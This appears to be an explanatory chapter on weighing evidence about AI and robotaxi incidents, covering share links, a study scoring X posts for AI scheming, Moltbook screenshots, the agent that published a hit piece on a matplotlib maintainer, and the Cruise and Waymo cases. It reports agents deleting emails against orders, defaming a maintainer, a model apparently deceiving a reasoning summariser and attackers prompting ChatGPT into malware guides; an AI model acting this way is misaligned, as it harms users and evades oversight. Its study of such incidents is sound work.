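The next step is to look for instructions outside the conversation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* describes a setting that applies a user's standing instructions to every chat. Someone who wrote "answer as a machine that wants to escape" there could get alarming replies to innocent questions. People who open a share link don't see these instructions, but the data export includes them. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can also draw on a user's past conversations, so an earlier role play could affect later answers. It is best to ask about memory early, because OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for 30 days at most.

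Agents leave more traces than chatbots because they act on other systems. If an agent deleted a database, the database server may have logged the command. If it changed code, there may be a commit (a saved change with an author and a date). The author can set a commit's date to anything, so the times the hosting platform records for comments and code submissions are more reliable.

An agent's confession is much weaker evidence than a log. Users often ask an agent why it did something and post the reply, but the model generates that reply the same way as any other text, and it may be agreeing with the user's accusation.

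Investigators can also try to reproduce the behaviour, using the same model version, settings and full conversation. If a model gives a certain answer with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an answer that comes up once in 50 attempts, 20 attempts give only a 33 per cent chance of seeing it, and it takes 149 to reach 95 per cent. A few failed attempts are therefore weak evidence of forgery. A successful attempt shows that the model can produce such an answer, but does not show that the screenshot is genuine.

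Finally, the investigator checks what the person who posted the screenshot stands to gain. That person may sell a rival product or a security tool, or earn money from views.

### What a share link proves

A share link opens a copy of a conversation on the AI company's website. Share links are harder to fake than screenshots because the page comes from the company's server and the user can't simply retype the model's answer. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) write in *Scheming in the wild* that such links "cannot be doctored or faked", but the user still has a good deal of control over what a visitor sees.

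A shared ChatGPT link may contain only one response, so a user could ask the model to recite a threat and then share the reply without the request. The link is also anonymous by default, the user can update its contents later, and it stops working if the user deletes the conversation. Claude's links leave less room for selective sharing because they include every message sent before sharing, according to Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats*.

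Criminals have already used shared ChatGPT links in malware campaigns. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* describes attackers who used carefully written prompts to make ChatGPT produce a guide to installing malware, then cleaned up the earlier dialogue before sharing the chat. *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026) reports another campaign, in which attackers wrote their own page code to make a shared ChatGPT page show a false outage notice instead of a conversation.

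A link to an ordinary shared conversation is therefore good evidence that the model produced the visible answer, but not good evidence of what led to it. To determine that, the investigator still needs the whole conversation and the custom instructions. An investigator who replies to a shared ChatGPT conversation gets a private copy in their account, and OpenAI says this copy remains if the owner deletes the link.

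### A search through 3.4 million posts

In April 2026, Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published the largest attempt so far to collect AI incidents from screenshots and share links. They did this partly because they expected databases built on news reports to miss technical cases. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals (goals that differ from what the user or developer wants). They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be misaligned or covert without being both, so an agent that openly deletes a file against instructions can count.

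The researchers collected posts from X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

| Stage | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Search for posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and include an image or share link | 3,391,950 posts |
| Pre-screening | A cheap language model removes unrelated posts but keeps doubtful ones | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 reads the text and images and scores the evidence from 0 to 9 | 895 posts with a score of 5 or more |
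| Merging | Software groups posts about the same event, and reviewers check the larger groups | 698 incidents |

The study's abstract calls the 183,420 posts "transcripts", but they are only the posts that the cheap model did not rule out. About one in 200 of them later scored 5.

| Score | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant, a joke or promotion | Excluded |
| 1 | An ordinary error, or misuse by the user | Excluded |
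| 2 | A claim without evidence | Excluded |
| 3 | Some evidence, but an innocent explanation is at least as plausible | Excluded |
| 4 | Unusual behaviour, but the evidence is incomplete or an innocent explanation remains plausible | Excluded |
| 5 | Clear evidence that makes an innocent explanation less plausible, but it is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are credibility concerns | 516 |
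| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour with limited scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of significant misalignment or notable concealment | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

Nearly three-quarters of the incidents score exactly at the threshold. Raising it by one point would cut the total from 698 to 182, so the total depends heavily on borderline judgements.

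The researchers identified four ways in which a report could mislead them and wrote instructions for the scoring model to counter each one.

| Risk | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Someone forged the transcript | Mark down jokes, memes, scams and promotion, and judge whether the evidence is plausible |
| The user lied or exaggerated | Mark down unclear context and likely misunderstandings, and choose the lower score when in doubt |
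| The system made an ordinary error | Treat doubtful cases as errors |
| The behaviour occurred in an experiment | Identify tests, which the researchers then leave out |

All four countermeasures depend mainly on a language model reading the post. This can remove obvious jokes, but a careful forgery can look as plausible as a real screenshot. Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked into the background of some incidents but did not routinely contact the people who posted them. One screenshot appears to show Claude using its hidden reasoning to try to deceive a second model that summarises that reasoning for the user, and they say they cannot verify it. They accept that some reports may be false and compare their collection to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected reactions to medicines. Such a collection is useful for finding cases to investigate, but inclusion in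 it does not mean an incident has been verified.

The study also made some errors in merging duplicates. Its appendix counts five posts about the coding agent Replit as five incidents, although it describes two of them as later reports of deletions already on the list and another as a round-up of several agents' destructive actions. One of the deletions seems to be a well-known case from July 2025, before the study period. These errors are few compared with the total of 698, but the reviewers checked only groups of three or more posts, so there may be others.

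### Weighted kappa and the 52-post test

To choose a scoring model, the researchers gave 52 posts to two human experts and nine language models. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, a statistic for two raters who use an ordered scale. It allows for agreement by chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. In the quadratic version used here, the penalty for a disagreement is the square of the difference between the scores:

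κ = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the average squared difference between the two raters' scores for the same post. Dₑ is the average squared difference across all pairings of one rater's scores with the other's, which shows how much they would disagree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

In this invented example, two raters score five posts.

| Post | Rater A | Rater B | Squared difference |
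|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Dₒ is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. The 25 possible pairs of scores have an average squared difference of 11.68, so kappa is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 11.68, or 0.97. This is almost perfect agreement, but with a threshold of 5 the raters would disagree about whether posts 3 and 4 were incidents. Kappa can therefore be high even when raters disagree at the threshold, where most of the study's incidents lie.

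The two experts agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the models, with 0.77 against the experts' consensus, and was also the most consistent when it scored the same posts again. This doesn't show that it judges posts better than an expert does, because the consensus was usually the average of two people's scores, which is steadier than either person's score and so easier to agree with. The researchers also picked the best of nine models on the same 52 posts they used to report its performance, which tends to overstate that performance.

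The experts also saw only the posts and their images, so the test shows that the model grades evidence much as an expert would, not that the events happened. Kappa also does not measure the rate of false alarms, which matters a lot when genuine cases are rare, as it does for AI video detectors. If the model wrongly scored one in 500 of the pre-screened posts at 5 or more, about 370 of the 895 reports would be mistakes.

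### More incidents or more reporting?

The number of incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed pre-screening increased by a factor of 1.7 and negative posts about AI by a factor of 1.3. The rise in incidents is far too large to be day-to-day chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the volume of both types of post. Growth in general discussion of AI on X is therefore not enough to explain it.

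This adjustment doesn't account for changes in how readily people post good evidence when an agent does something odd. In late February, an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw deleted hundreds of a user's emails and ignored her orders to stop. The study found 112 posts about this event and merged them into one incident, but merging can't correct for other users who read the story and then posted screenshots of their own agents.

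More people were also using agents. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and several companies released more capable coding agents during the study. If people ran five times as many agents and each was as likely to misbehave as before, the number of incidents would grow fivefold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge both explanations and say their method cannot reliably track changes in how prone models are to scheming.

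The true number of incidents probably rose, because many more people were giving agents access to their files and accounts. But the figures don't show that it rose fivefold, or that the models became worse. To find out, researchers would need to know how many agent sessions took place each month and how many went wrong, including those nobody posted about. Only the companies have most of that information.

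### The Moltbook screenshots

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where AI agents posted and people watched, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, screenshots spread in which agents seemed to found a religion, threaten humanity and ask for private channels that people could not read. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) describes headlines about agents that wanted a secret language to avoid humans.

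9to5Mac's *‘Reddit for bots’ Moltbook (probably) isn’t being used to plot an AI* quotes Harlan Stewart, who looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He linked two of them to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and said the third showed a post that didn't exist. People selling messaging apps for agents have an interest in spreading stories about agents that want to send private messages. Stewart worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could endanger humanity, so he had little reason to play the story down.

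His finding covers only three screenshots, and it is hard to distinguish a post that never existed from one that was deleted. But finding the post on Moltbook would not have proved much either. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that a security flaw let people post as any agent. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents.

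Li tried to separate the agents' own posts from those that people had prompted. OpenClaw agents on Moltbook normally wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. Li measured this regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their average. Intervals of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours give about 0.02, while intervals of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 11.5 hours give a value well above 1. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and values above 1 as a sign of human prompting.

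Li then looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes. Three had irregular timing, one was between regular and irregular, and two had posted too little to classify. None was clearly autonomous, but this is limited evidence because only 26.5 per cent of the accounts Li could classify had regular timing. If four accounts were picked at random from that classifiable group, there is a 29 per cent chance that none would have regular timing.

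The timing test can also misclassify individual accounts. An account with three posts has only two intervals to judge by, and an agent may post irregularly because it sometimes has nothing to post. Regular timing doesn't rule out human influence, since a person may have written the agent's instructions.

Even a post that an agent wrote without prompting would not show that the agent was plotting. Kahn points out that language models learn from science fiction and from forums where people often ask to talk privately, so an agent on a Reddit-like forum may be imitating both.

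### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The account replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice, as Willison (2026) reported on 12 February. The post was about 1,100 words long, and its author used the name MJ Rathbun.

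The code submission, the comments and the blog post were all public, so nobody had to rely on a screenshot. The difficult question was whether an AI agent had decided to attack Shambaugh or a person had told it to.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh collected the times of GitHub activity by the account that attacked him, using a method sent by a reader, Robert Lehmann. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that period. One person could hardly have kept this up, so software was very likely doing the posting. But the timing doesn't show whether somebody sent the software an instruction during those first eight hours.

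He also asked the agent's operator to come forward and suggested a way for them to prove who they were. They would send him a unique key, then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Since only someone with access to the account could do this, the test shows who can use the account now, but not what that person did earlier.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, and called the project a "social experiment". Shambaugh published much of the operator's account. The agent ran on OpenClaw, on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, and switched between models from several companies. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported other people's comments, the operator usually replied with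 something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, a file that describes an OpenClaw agent's personality and that the agent can edit. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". It contained no instruction to attack anyone, and it included one not to "be an asshole". The operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared, so the agent may have written them.

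Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave his personal odds for each.

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without direction | 75% | Long, regular activity; research and writing too fast for a person; a later apology | The operator could have sent messages at any time |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | Anonymity, a half-hearted apology and six days' delay | Nobody had much reason to expect the post to go viral |
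| A person pretended to be an agent | 5% | No known earlier attack of this kind; people had posed as agents on Moltbook | The account's speed and round-the-clock activity |

These odds seem reasonable, but some of the evidence for the first explanation comes from the operator. Shambaugh notes that the SOUL.md in the operator's statement matches one that the agent published, apart from a few missing lines at the end. The match is weak support because the operator had access to the agent's blog and could have written both. Even if the first explanation is right and the operator did not order the attack, it could still have been a foreseeable result of how the operator set up the agent. The operator had told it to answer critics without asking and may have written the line about not standing down.

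Shaffer Shane and colleagues gave this incident their only score of 8. They say that further investigation appeared to point to strategic misalignment rather than malicious prompting, but this conclusion depends partly on the operator's unverified statement. The summary on the AI Incident Database's *SOUL.md* page is more cautious, attributing the account of events to Shambaugh and stating that the operator and the underlying model "were not identified".

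Some press coverage was also unreliable. The technology site Ars Technica published quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he never wrote, and later admitted that an AI tool had made them up. Shambaugh suspects the tool invented them because his blog blocks AI systems from reading it. Anyone who relied on the article without checking his blog would have repeated false evidence about a real incident.

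The best evidence about who ordered the attack would be the messages between the operator and the agent, and the earlier versions of SOUL.md. The operator has deleted the virtual machine and its server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). The companies whose models the agent used may still have some of the messages, but each would have only part of the conversation because the operator switched between companies.

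## Weighing footage against company and official accounts

In the matplotlib case, the operator is the only source for what they told the agent. A robotaxi or robot incident usually has several sources: a clip, the people nearby, the company, and the police or a regulator. When these conflict, investigators do better to judge each claim separately than to believe everything from the most trustworthy source, because a source can be right about one fact and wrong about another.

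### Judging one claim at a time

1. Split each account into single claims that could each be true or false. "Our car stopped briefly and did not affect the rescue" contains three: the car stopped, it soon moved again, and the rescue went as it would have without the car. "Briefly" needs a number before anyone can check it. Words such as "appropriately" and "recklessly" are judgements, so the investigator sets them aside.
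2. List who could have observed each fact. A person on the pavement can see that a car isn't moving, but not why. The company's logs show when the car stopped, but usually not when the ambulance reached the patient. A dispatcher has the arrival time and may never have seen the car.
3. Note what each source stands to gain. A company wants to avoid blame, the person who filmed may want views, and a fire service may not want to admit that it arrived late. Having an interest doesn't make a claim false, but it matters a lot when nobody else can check the claim. An admission that hurts the source making it deserves extra weight.
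4. Trace each claim to the person who first made it, and count all later copies as one source.
5. Look for evidence that would differ between the versions. If the company says its car waited ten seconds and a witness says two minutes, one photograph of the stationary car is useless, because both versions include a stationary car. Two photographs taken a minute apart would settle it.
6. Give each claim one of four labels.

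| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Established | Independent sources agree, or the party that the fact hurts admits it, and no good evidence points the other way |
| Probable | The evidence clearly favours the claim but depends on one source or an inference |
| Disputed | Sources in a position to know contradict each other, and other evidence doesn't settle the matter |
| Unknown | Nobody in a position to know has given usable evidence |

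If the evidence refutes a claim, the investigator states the opposite claim and labels that, for example "established: the car did not stop at once". A denial without evidence doesn't make a claim "disputed" if good evidence already supports it. Otherwise a company could change the label of any fact by denying it. Each label needs a date, because new footage can change it.

### Combining evidence with odds

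Bayes' rule gives the effect of each piece of evidence on the probability of a claim. The section on AI video detectors used its odds form, which is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing.

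Suppose the claim is that a robotaxi delayed an ambulance, and one in five similar past claims was true. The starting odds that it is true are then 1 to 4. The figures in this example are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if true | Probability if false | Ratio | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 20% |
| A bystander posts that the ambulance could not get past | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 43% |
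| The company denies any delay | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 33% |
| The ambulance's position record shows it standing behind the car for a minute | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 80% |

The company would probably deny the delay whether or not it happened, so its denial is weak evidence. The position record is much stronger evidence because such a record would be surprising if the claim were false.

Now suppose ten accounts repost the bystander's message before any other evidence arrives. People will repost it whether or not it is true, so each repost has a ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 43 per cent. Someone who mistook the ten accounts for independent witnesses would multiply the odds by 3 ten times, or by 59,049 in total. That would raise the odds from 1:4 to about 14,762:1, a probability of 99.99 per cent.

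Real witnesses can also be partly dependent. If a second person stood beside the first and they talked before posting, the second account might have a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3, which would raise the probability from 43 to 53 per cent. The ratio should measure how much more likely the second account is if the claim is true than if it is false, given the first account.

The starting odds are often a guess, so it helps to try several. Together, the three pieces of evidence in the table multiply the odds by 16, which raises a starting probability of 5 per cent to 46 per cent, and one of 50 per cent to 94 per cent. An investigator who can't defend a narrower range should publish a label instead of a percentage. The calculation can still show which piece of evidence the conclusion depends on.

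### The thirteen-second clip

In June 2023, a viral video showed an empty robotaxi near the scene of a San Francisco shooting that wounded nine people. The car belonged to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). NBC Washington describes a first responder yelling at the car to move because it was blocking emergency vehicles. The person who filmed the video called the robotaxi reckless, and local media and politicians took up the story.

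The police and fire departments later denied that the car had obstructed the response. The police wrote in an email that the car "did not delay police, fire, or other emergency personnel" as they arrived or left, and that it did not interfere with their investigation.

The clip is good evidence that the car was there and that a responder wanted it to move, but poor evidence that it caused a delay. It lasts 13 seconds and shows little of the surrounding area, so it can't rule out another lane or street that vehicles could use. A responder might well shout at a car in an awkward place whether or not it was holding anyone up, so the shouting is only weak evidence of a delay.

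The emergency services were in a much better position to know when their vehicles arrived and left. They might have wanted to deny a slow response, but they could also have used a robotaxi as an excuse for one. The fire department doesn't seem to have been protecting Cruise, since its first statement about a Cruise collision four months later left out the human driver who had hit the victim first.

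The car therefore probably did not delay the response. Dispatch times or the vehicles' position records could establish this, but the quoted email contains neither.

In NBC's summary, the officials' position is that the car didn't get in anyone's way, which goes further than the email and is hard to reconcile with a responder yelling at the car. A car can block one person for a few seconds without delaying the rescue, so whether this one briefly obstructed somebody remains disputed.

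Officials don't always clear the company. In the Austin case, they described a worse obstruction than the one in the viral video.

### How KitKat died

Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a Waymo car ran over KitKat, a cat that lived at Randa's Market on 16th Street in San Francisco. Three days later, Waymo confirmed that its car had hit him. The company said that the car had stopped to pick up passengers and that "a nearby cat darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away".

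Mission Local (2025), a neighbourhood news site, interviewed two witnesses the next morning. They said the cat had sat in front of the car for about seven seconds, then walked underneath and headed for the pavement as the car pulled away. The right rear tyre ran over him.

The shop's security camera recorded the event, but the shop's owner, Mike Zeidan, did not release the footage until December. The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) describes Meg Brigman rushing over, crouching by the car and trying to lure the cat out. The cat retreated towards the back of the car, which then drove off. A second article in Mission Local (2025) reports that the cat was under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds before the car left. The car moved within seconds of Brigman backing away a couple of feet.

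| Claim | Source | What the footage adds | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car had stopped to pick up passengers | Waymo | Shows it waiting at the kerb | Established |
| The cat went under the car | Waymo and witnesses | Supports it | Established |
| He went under as the car was pulling away | Waymo | Shows him going under well before that | Opposite established |
| He first sat in front of the car for several seconds | Two witnesses | Supports their account, according to Mission Local | Probable |
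| A woman crouched by the car just before it left | Brigman, and later Waymo | Shows her | Established |
| The car detected the cat before he went under it | Nobody has published evidence | Cannot show it | Unknown |

SFist, a local news site, judged Waymo's statement more favorably. It wrote that Waymo had said the cat darted under the car before it drove off, and that this was true. But Waymo had said "as it was pulling away", which suggests that the car had almost no time to react. The footage shows that the car had been stopped over the cat for some time. Copying out a statement's exact words before checking them avoids this kind of mistake.

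The witnesses were right about the order of events, and they described it five weeks before the footage came out, so they can't have fitted their story to it. But they weren't fully independent. Mission Local later named them as Benjamin Wallo and Elisa Massenzio, who had both just left the same bar. Wallo is Brigman's partner, according to The New York Times, and Brigman had been drinking there too. Mission Local's first report of their account didn't mention Brigman either, so until December both published versions lacked what may be the most important detail.

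Waymo later said it had left her out because it did not want to suggest that she was to blame. That may be true, but its motive is unknown, and it could have mentioned a pedestrian without criticising her. The omission also helped the company, because a woman kneeling in front of a car is a warning that a human driver might have noticed.

A Waymo spokeswoman described the company's video to the Times, and her description matched the shop's footage. But Waymo did not reply when Mission Local asked to see the video, so it doesn't yet count as a second recording.

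According to Mission Local's description of a still, the clock on the shop's recording read 23:49:31 on 27 October 2023. The year is wrong, and the witnesses put the event at about 11:40 pm. Neither error affects the 25-second measurement, which depends only on how fast the clock ran.

Another witness, Jeff Klein, was driving past and said the Waymo swerved in front of him faster than a human would have driven. Checking his claim would require a measurement of the Waymo's speed, and no one has published one.

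Whether a human driver would have killed the cat is also disputed, and the footage can't settle it. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor, told Mission Local that a driver would probably have seen him go under the car and understood that he was still there. Waymo pointed out that people can't see underneath their cars either. Brigman argues that a driver who saw her kneeling and looking under the car would have stopped to ask what was wrong. The footage shows that she was there to be seen, but not that a driver would have stopped.

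### The Cruise collision of October 2023

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, ran over her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. Cruise later said in a blog post that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

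The first two public accounts were incomplete. The fire department announced that rescuers had found a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle but did not mention the Nissan. Cruise told reporters about the Nissan but not about the dragging.

The fullest account of what the company did next is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise and GM commissioned the report, and Cruise (2024) filed it with a state regulator. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators.

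#### What Cruise told reporters

At 12:16 am, Cruise's communications staff drafted a line for reporters saying the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The lawyers found that these staff did not yet know it was wrong. At 3:45 am, an engineer posted in an internal channel that the car had driven on another one or two car lengths. More than 100 people attended a 6 am meeting where the car's movement was discussed, and by 6:28 staff had a link to a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the car dragging the pedestrian.

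Senior managers then decided to keep the original public statement and not to give reporters the full video. Staff kept using the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon. The line had begun as a mistake, but by then members of the communications team knew it was false.

CNBC, ABC News and Engadget all reported that the car had stopped at once or come to a complete stop. The lawyers list all three among the outlets that received Cruise's account, so the articles count as one source for this claim, though a reader might have taken them for three independent confirmations.

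Reporters saw a 21-second video, slowed down from a 14-second recording, that ended at about the moment the Cruise car reached the woman. In notes on the report, Luu lists six versions of the footage, including clips of four and 12 seconds that staff cut to focus on the Nissan. The 21-second video showed real events and was good evidence that the Nissan hit her first, but it ended too early to show what the Cruise car did after the impact.

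Outsiders could have worked out the rest with ordinary geolocation. That morning, a Cruise engineer warned colleagues that people could compare footage from before the impact with social media videos of the car's final position. Markings in the street would show that it had moved.

The dragging became public on 6 October, when Forbes quoted a city politician, Aaron Peskin. The reporter had asked Cruise about it the day before and requested to see the video, but Cruise chose not to answer.

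#### What Cruise told officials

NHTSA and two California agencies regulated Cruise. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) authorises companies to carry passengers in them. Cruise contacted all three regulators and several city agencies on 3 October.

| Audience on 3 October | Video | What Cruise's staff said about the dragging |
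|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | 45-second version, with connection problems | Nothing |
| NHTSA | 45-second version, but the dragging did not play; Cruise sent a copy that afternoon | Nothing |
| DMV and highway patrol | Disputed | Nothing |
| CPUC, by telephone | None; whether Cruise offered it is disputed | Nothing |
| City transport, police and fire officials | 45-second version, several times, without problems | Confirmed it when officials asked |

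Cruise's staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and to answer any questions. The plan worked only in the last meeting, where officials saw the car start moving again and asked about it.

Cruise accepts that on 3 October its staff did not tell the DMV about the dragging, but the two sides disagree about how much of the video was shown. The DMV maintained that the footage ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended recalled playing the 45-second version, but one agreed with the DMV. An examination of the presenter's computer could not establish which file he had shown.

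The lawyers considered the 45-second version more likely, partly because staff had decided beforehand to show it. Ten days later, Cruise showed the DMV a different recording, and an official reportedly objected, "this is not the video we saw, where is the 9 camera view?" The official may have meant the full video, which would support Cruise, but could also have meant the 12-second or 14-second version, because Luu's list shows that those had nine camera views too.

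The afternoon meeting with city officials is more useful evidence. When the full video played properly, officials noticed the movement, as did two Cruise employees who had never seen it before. If the DMV's officials had seen the same footage, one of them would probably have asked about it. This isn't conclusive, because some Cruise staff thought the city officials had looked away in shock, and the mayor's adviser reportedly noticed the movement without asking about the dragging. But a message apologising for "bandwidth issues" just after the DMV meeting supports the simple explanation that the full video froze or cut out before the dragging, in which case both sides could be honestly describing what they remember.

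Cruise therefore probably tried to show the DMV the full video, but the DMV probably did not see the dragging. If a press release included only the claim that Cruise "showed the full video", readers could not tell that the DMV had probably missed the dragging.

The dispute over the telephone call to the CPUC is harder to resolve. Jose Alvarado of Cruise said that he offered to show the video to the analyst, Ashlyn Kong, and that she declined. In *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*, Kong (2023) swore that he made no such offer and that he told her the car stopped immediately.

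Quinn Emanuel found support for Alvarado's account in two internal exchanges later that October. Alvarado told his manager in one that he had offered the video, and the manager wrote in the other that Cruise had offered it. Nothing in the report indicates that she had been on the call, so she was probably repeating what he had told her. The two messages show that Cruise's version existed before Kong's declaration, but they should count as one source.

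The California Public Utilities Commission also filed a second employee's declaration that she had received no offer. But her only contact with Cruise was a later written request for data, so she couldn't have known what Alvarado said to Kong. Whether the offer was made is still one person's word against another's.

Cruise's public claim about the CPUC is easier to check. On 24 October the company wrote in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with its regulators "including the full video". The CPUC received the video on 19 October, in reply to a 5 October request. Even if Alvarado did offer on the telephone to show it, Cruise had not shared it on its own initiative.

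#### Did Cruise intend to mislead?

Under its crash reporting rules, NHTSA asked companies to describe events before, during and after a crash. Cruise's first report, on the afternoon of 3 October, left out the dragging, and so did its second a week later. A paralegal who had not known about the dragging drafted the first report, and filed the second without a lawyer's review. Cruise included the dragging in its third report, in November, after GM urged it to.

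Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. The law firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and a fixation on correcting early reports that had left out the Nissan. It also pointed out that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video on the first day, which makes it less likely that the company was trying to hide the dragging.

The firm's clients were the companies under investigation, which makes some of its findings less reliable than others. Its finding that Cruise kept giving reporters a false account is very credible because it hurt the clients and came with copies of internal messages. Its conclusion about intent deserves less weight because it helped the clients and depended on interviews with people who had reason to defend themselves.

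Cruise's later agreement with prosecutors supports the opposite conclusion. The U.S. Attorney's Office press release *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced in November 2024 that the company had accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors deferred the case. This is an admission against the company's own interest, even though a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the intent behind the report counts as established under the rule above. The admission concerns the written report, so it doesn't settle what anyone intended in the DMV meeting.

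The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) states that leaving out essential facts can break the commission's rules even if nobody meant to mislead. The eventual penalty was $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) breaks down as $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information. The penalty therefore supports the claim that Cruise misled the commission, but not the claim that it meant to.

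The CPUC penalty also does not independently confirm the law firm's account. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024) reports that the CPUC declined to investigate for itself and relied on the report Cruise had paid for. NHTSA separately imposed a $1.5 million penalty. In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise stated that it had reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four of them to add missing details about its driving system.

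### When a company withholds video

A company's refusal to release its video suggests that it has something to hide, as people often assume, only if the company would probably have released a favourable video.

Withholding a video is much stronger evidence against a company if the company normally publishes footage that supports its account. Suppose a company publishes 40 per cent of the videos that support its account and 5 per cent of those that contradict it. It therefore withholds 60 per cent of the supporting videos and 95 per cent of the contradicting ones, so withholding a video has a likelihood ratio of 95 ÷ 60, or about 1.6, which is weak evidence against the company. If it usually published 90 per cent of the supporting videos, the ratio would be 95 ÷ 10, or 9.5.

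There are ordinary reasons to withhold a favourable video:

- Privacy. Footage may show an injured person, passengers or bystanders who have not agreed to appear. Cruise's chief executive reportedly wanted to avoid showing the woman's "traumatic" injuries, although his preferred four-second clip also kept attention on the Nissan.
- Litigation. Lawyers usually advise clients to say little before a lawsuit, because the other side can use a hasty statement against them. Cruise's staff raised legal concerns when the DMV asked for a longer recording.
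- Continuing inquiries. The NTSB generally bars companies that take part in its investigations from releasing information without its approval. A company may also not know yet what happened, as Cruise's communications staff did not on the first night.

People with no apparent reason to protect a company also withhold footage. Zeidan had lost his cat and had no evident reason to protect Waymo, but he kept his recording private for more than five weeks. He told the Times that the media attention had overwhelmed him, and he later released the recording because he wanted people to see the truth. His delay was not a reliable indication of what the recording showed.

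Cruise's behaviour was more suspicious because it changed. Its staff showed reporters a short video when they thought it cleared the company. When Forbes asked whether the car had dragged the woman, they stopped sharing video and said they had nothing to add to their earlier statement. Privacy can explain why a company won't show footage, but not why it won't correct a false statement about what the car did. Internally, the head of communications argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press", and the lawyers found that he wanted to avoid another round of news coverage.

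Even so, the silence alone would not have proved that the dragging happened. It would have justified looking harder for other evidence, such as the street markings in bystanders' videos or an official who had seen the full recording.

Silence towards a regulator is different, because the company may have a legal duty to answer and the regulator can compel it to do so. NHTSA's questions to Waymo about school buses are an example. Lost recordings also need separate treatment. A US federal court may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if the court finds that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, so routine deletion by a shop's camera system would not qualify.

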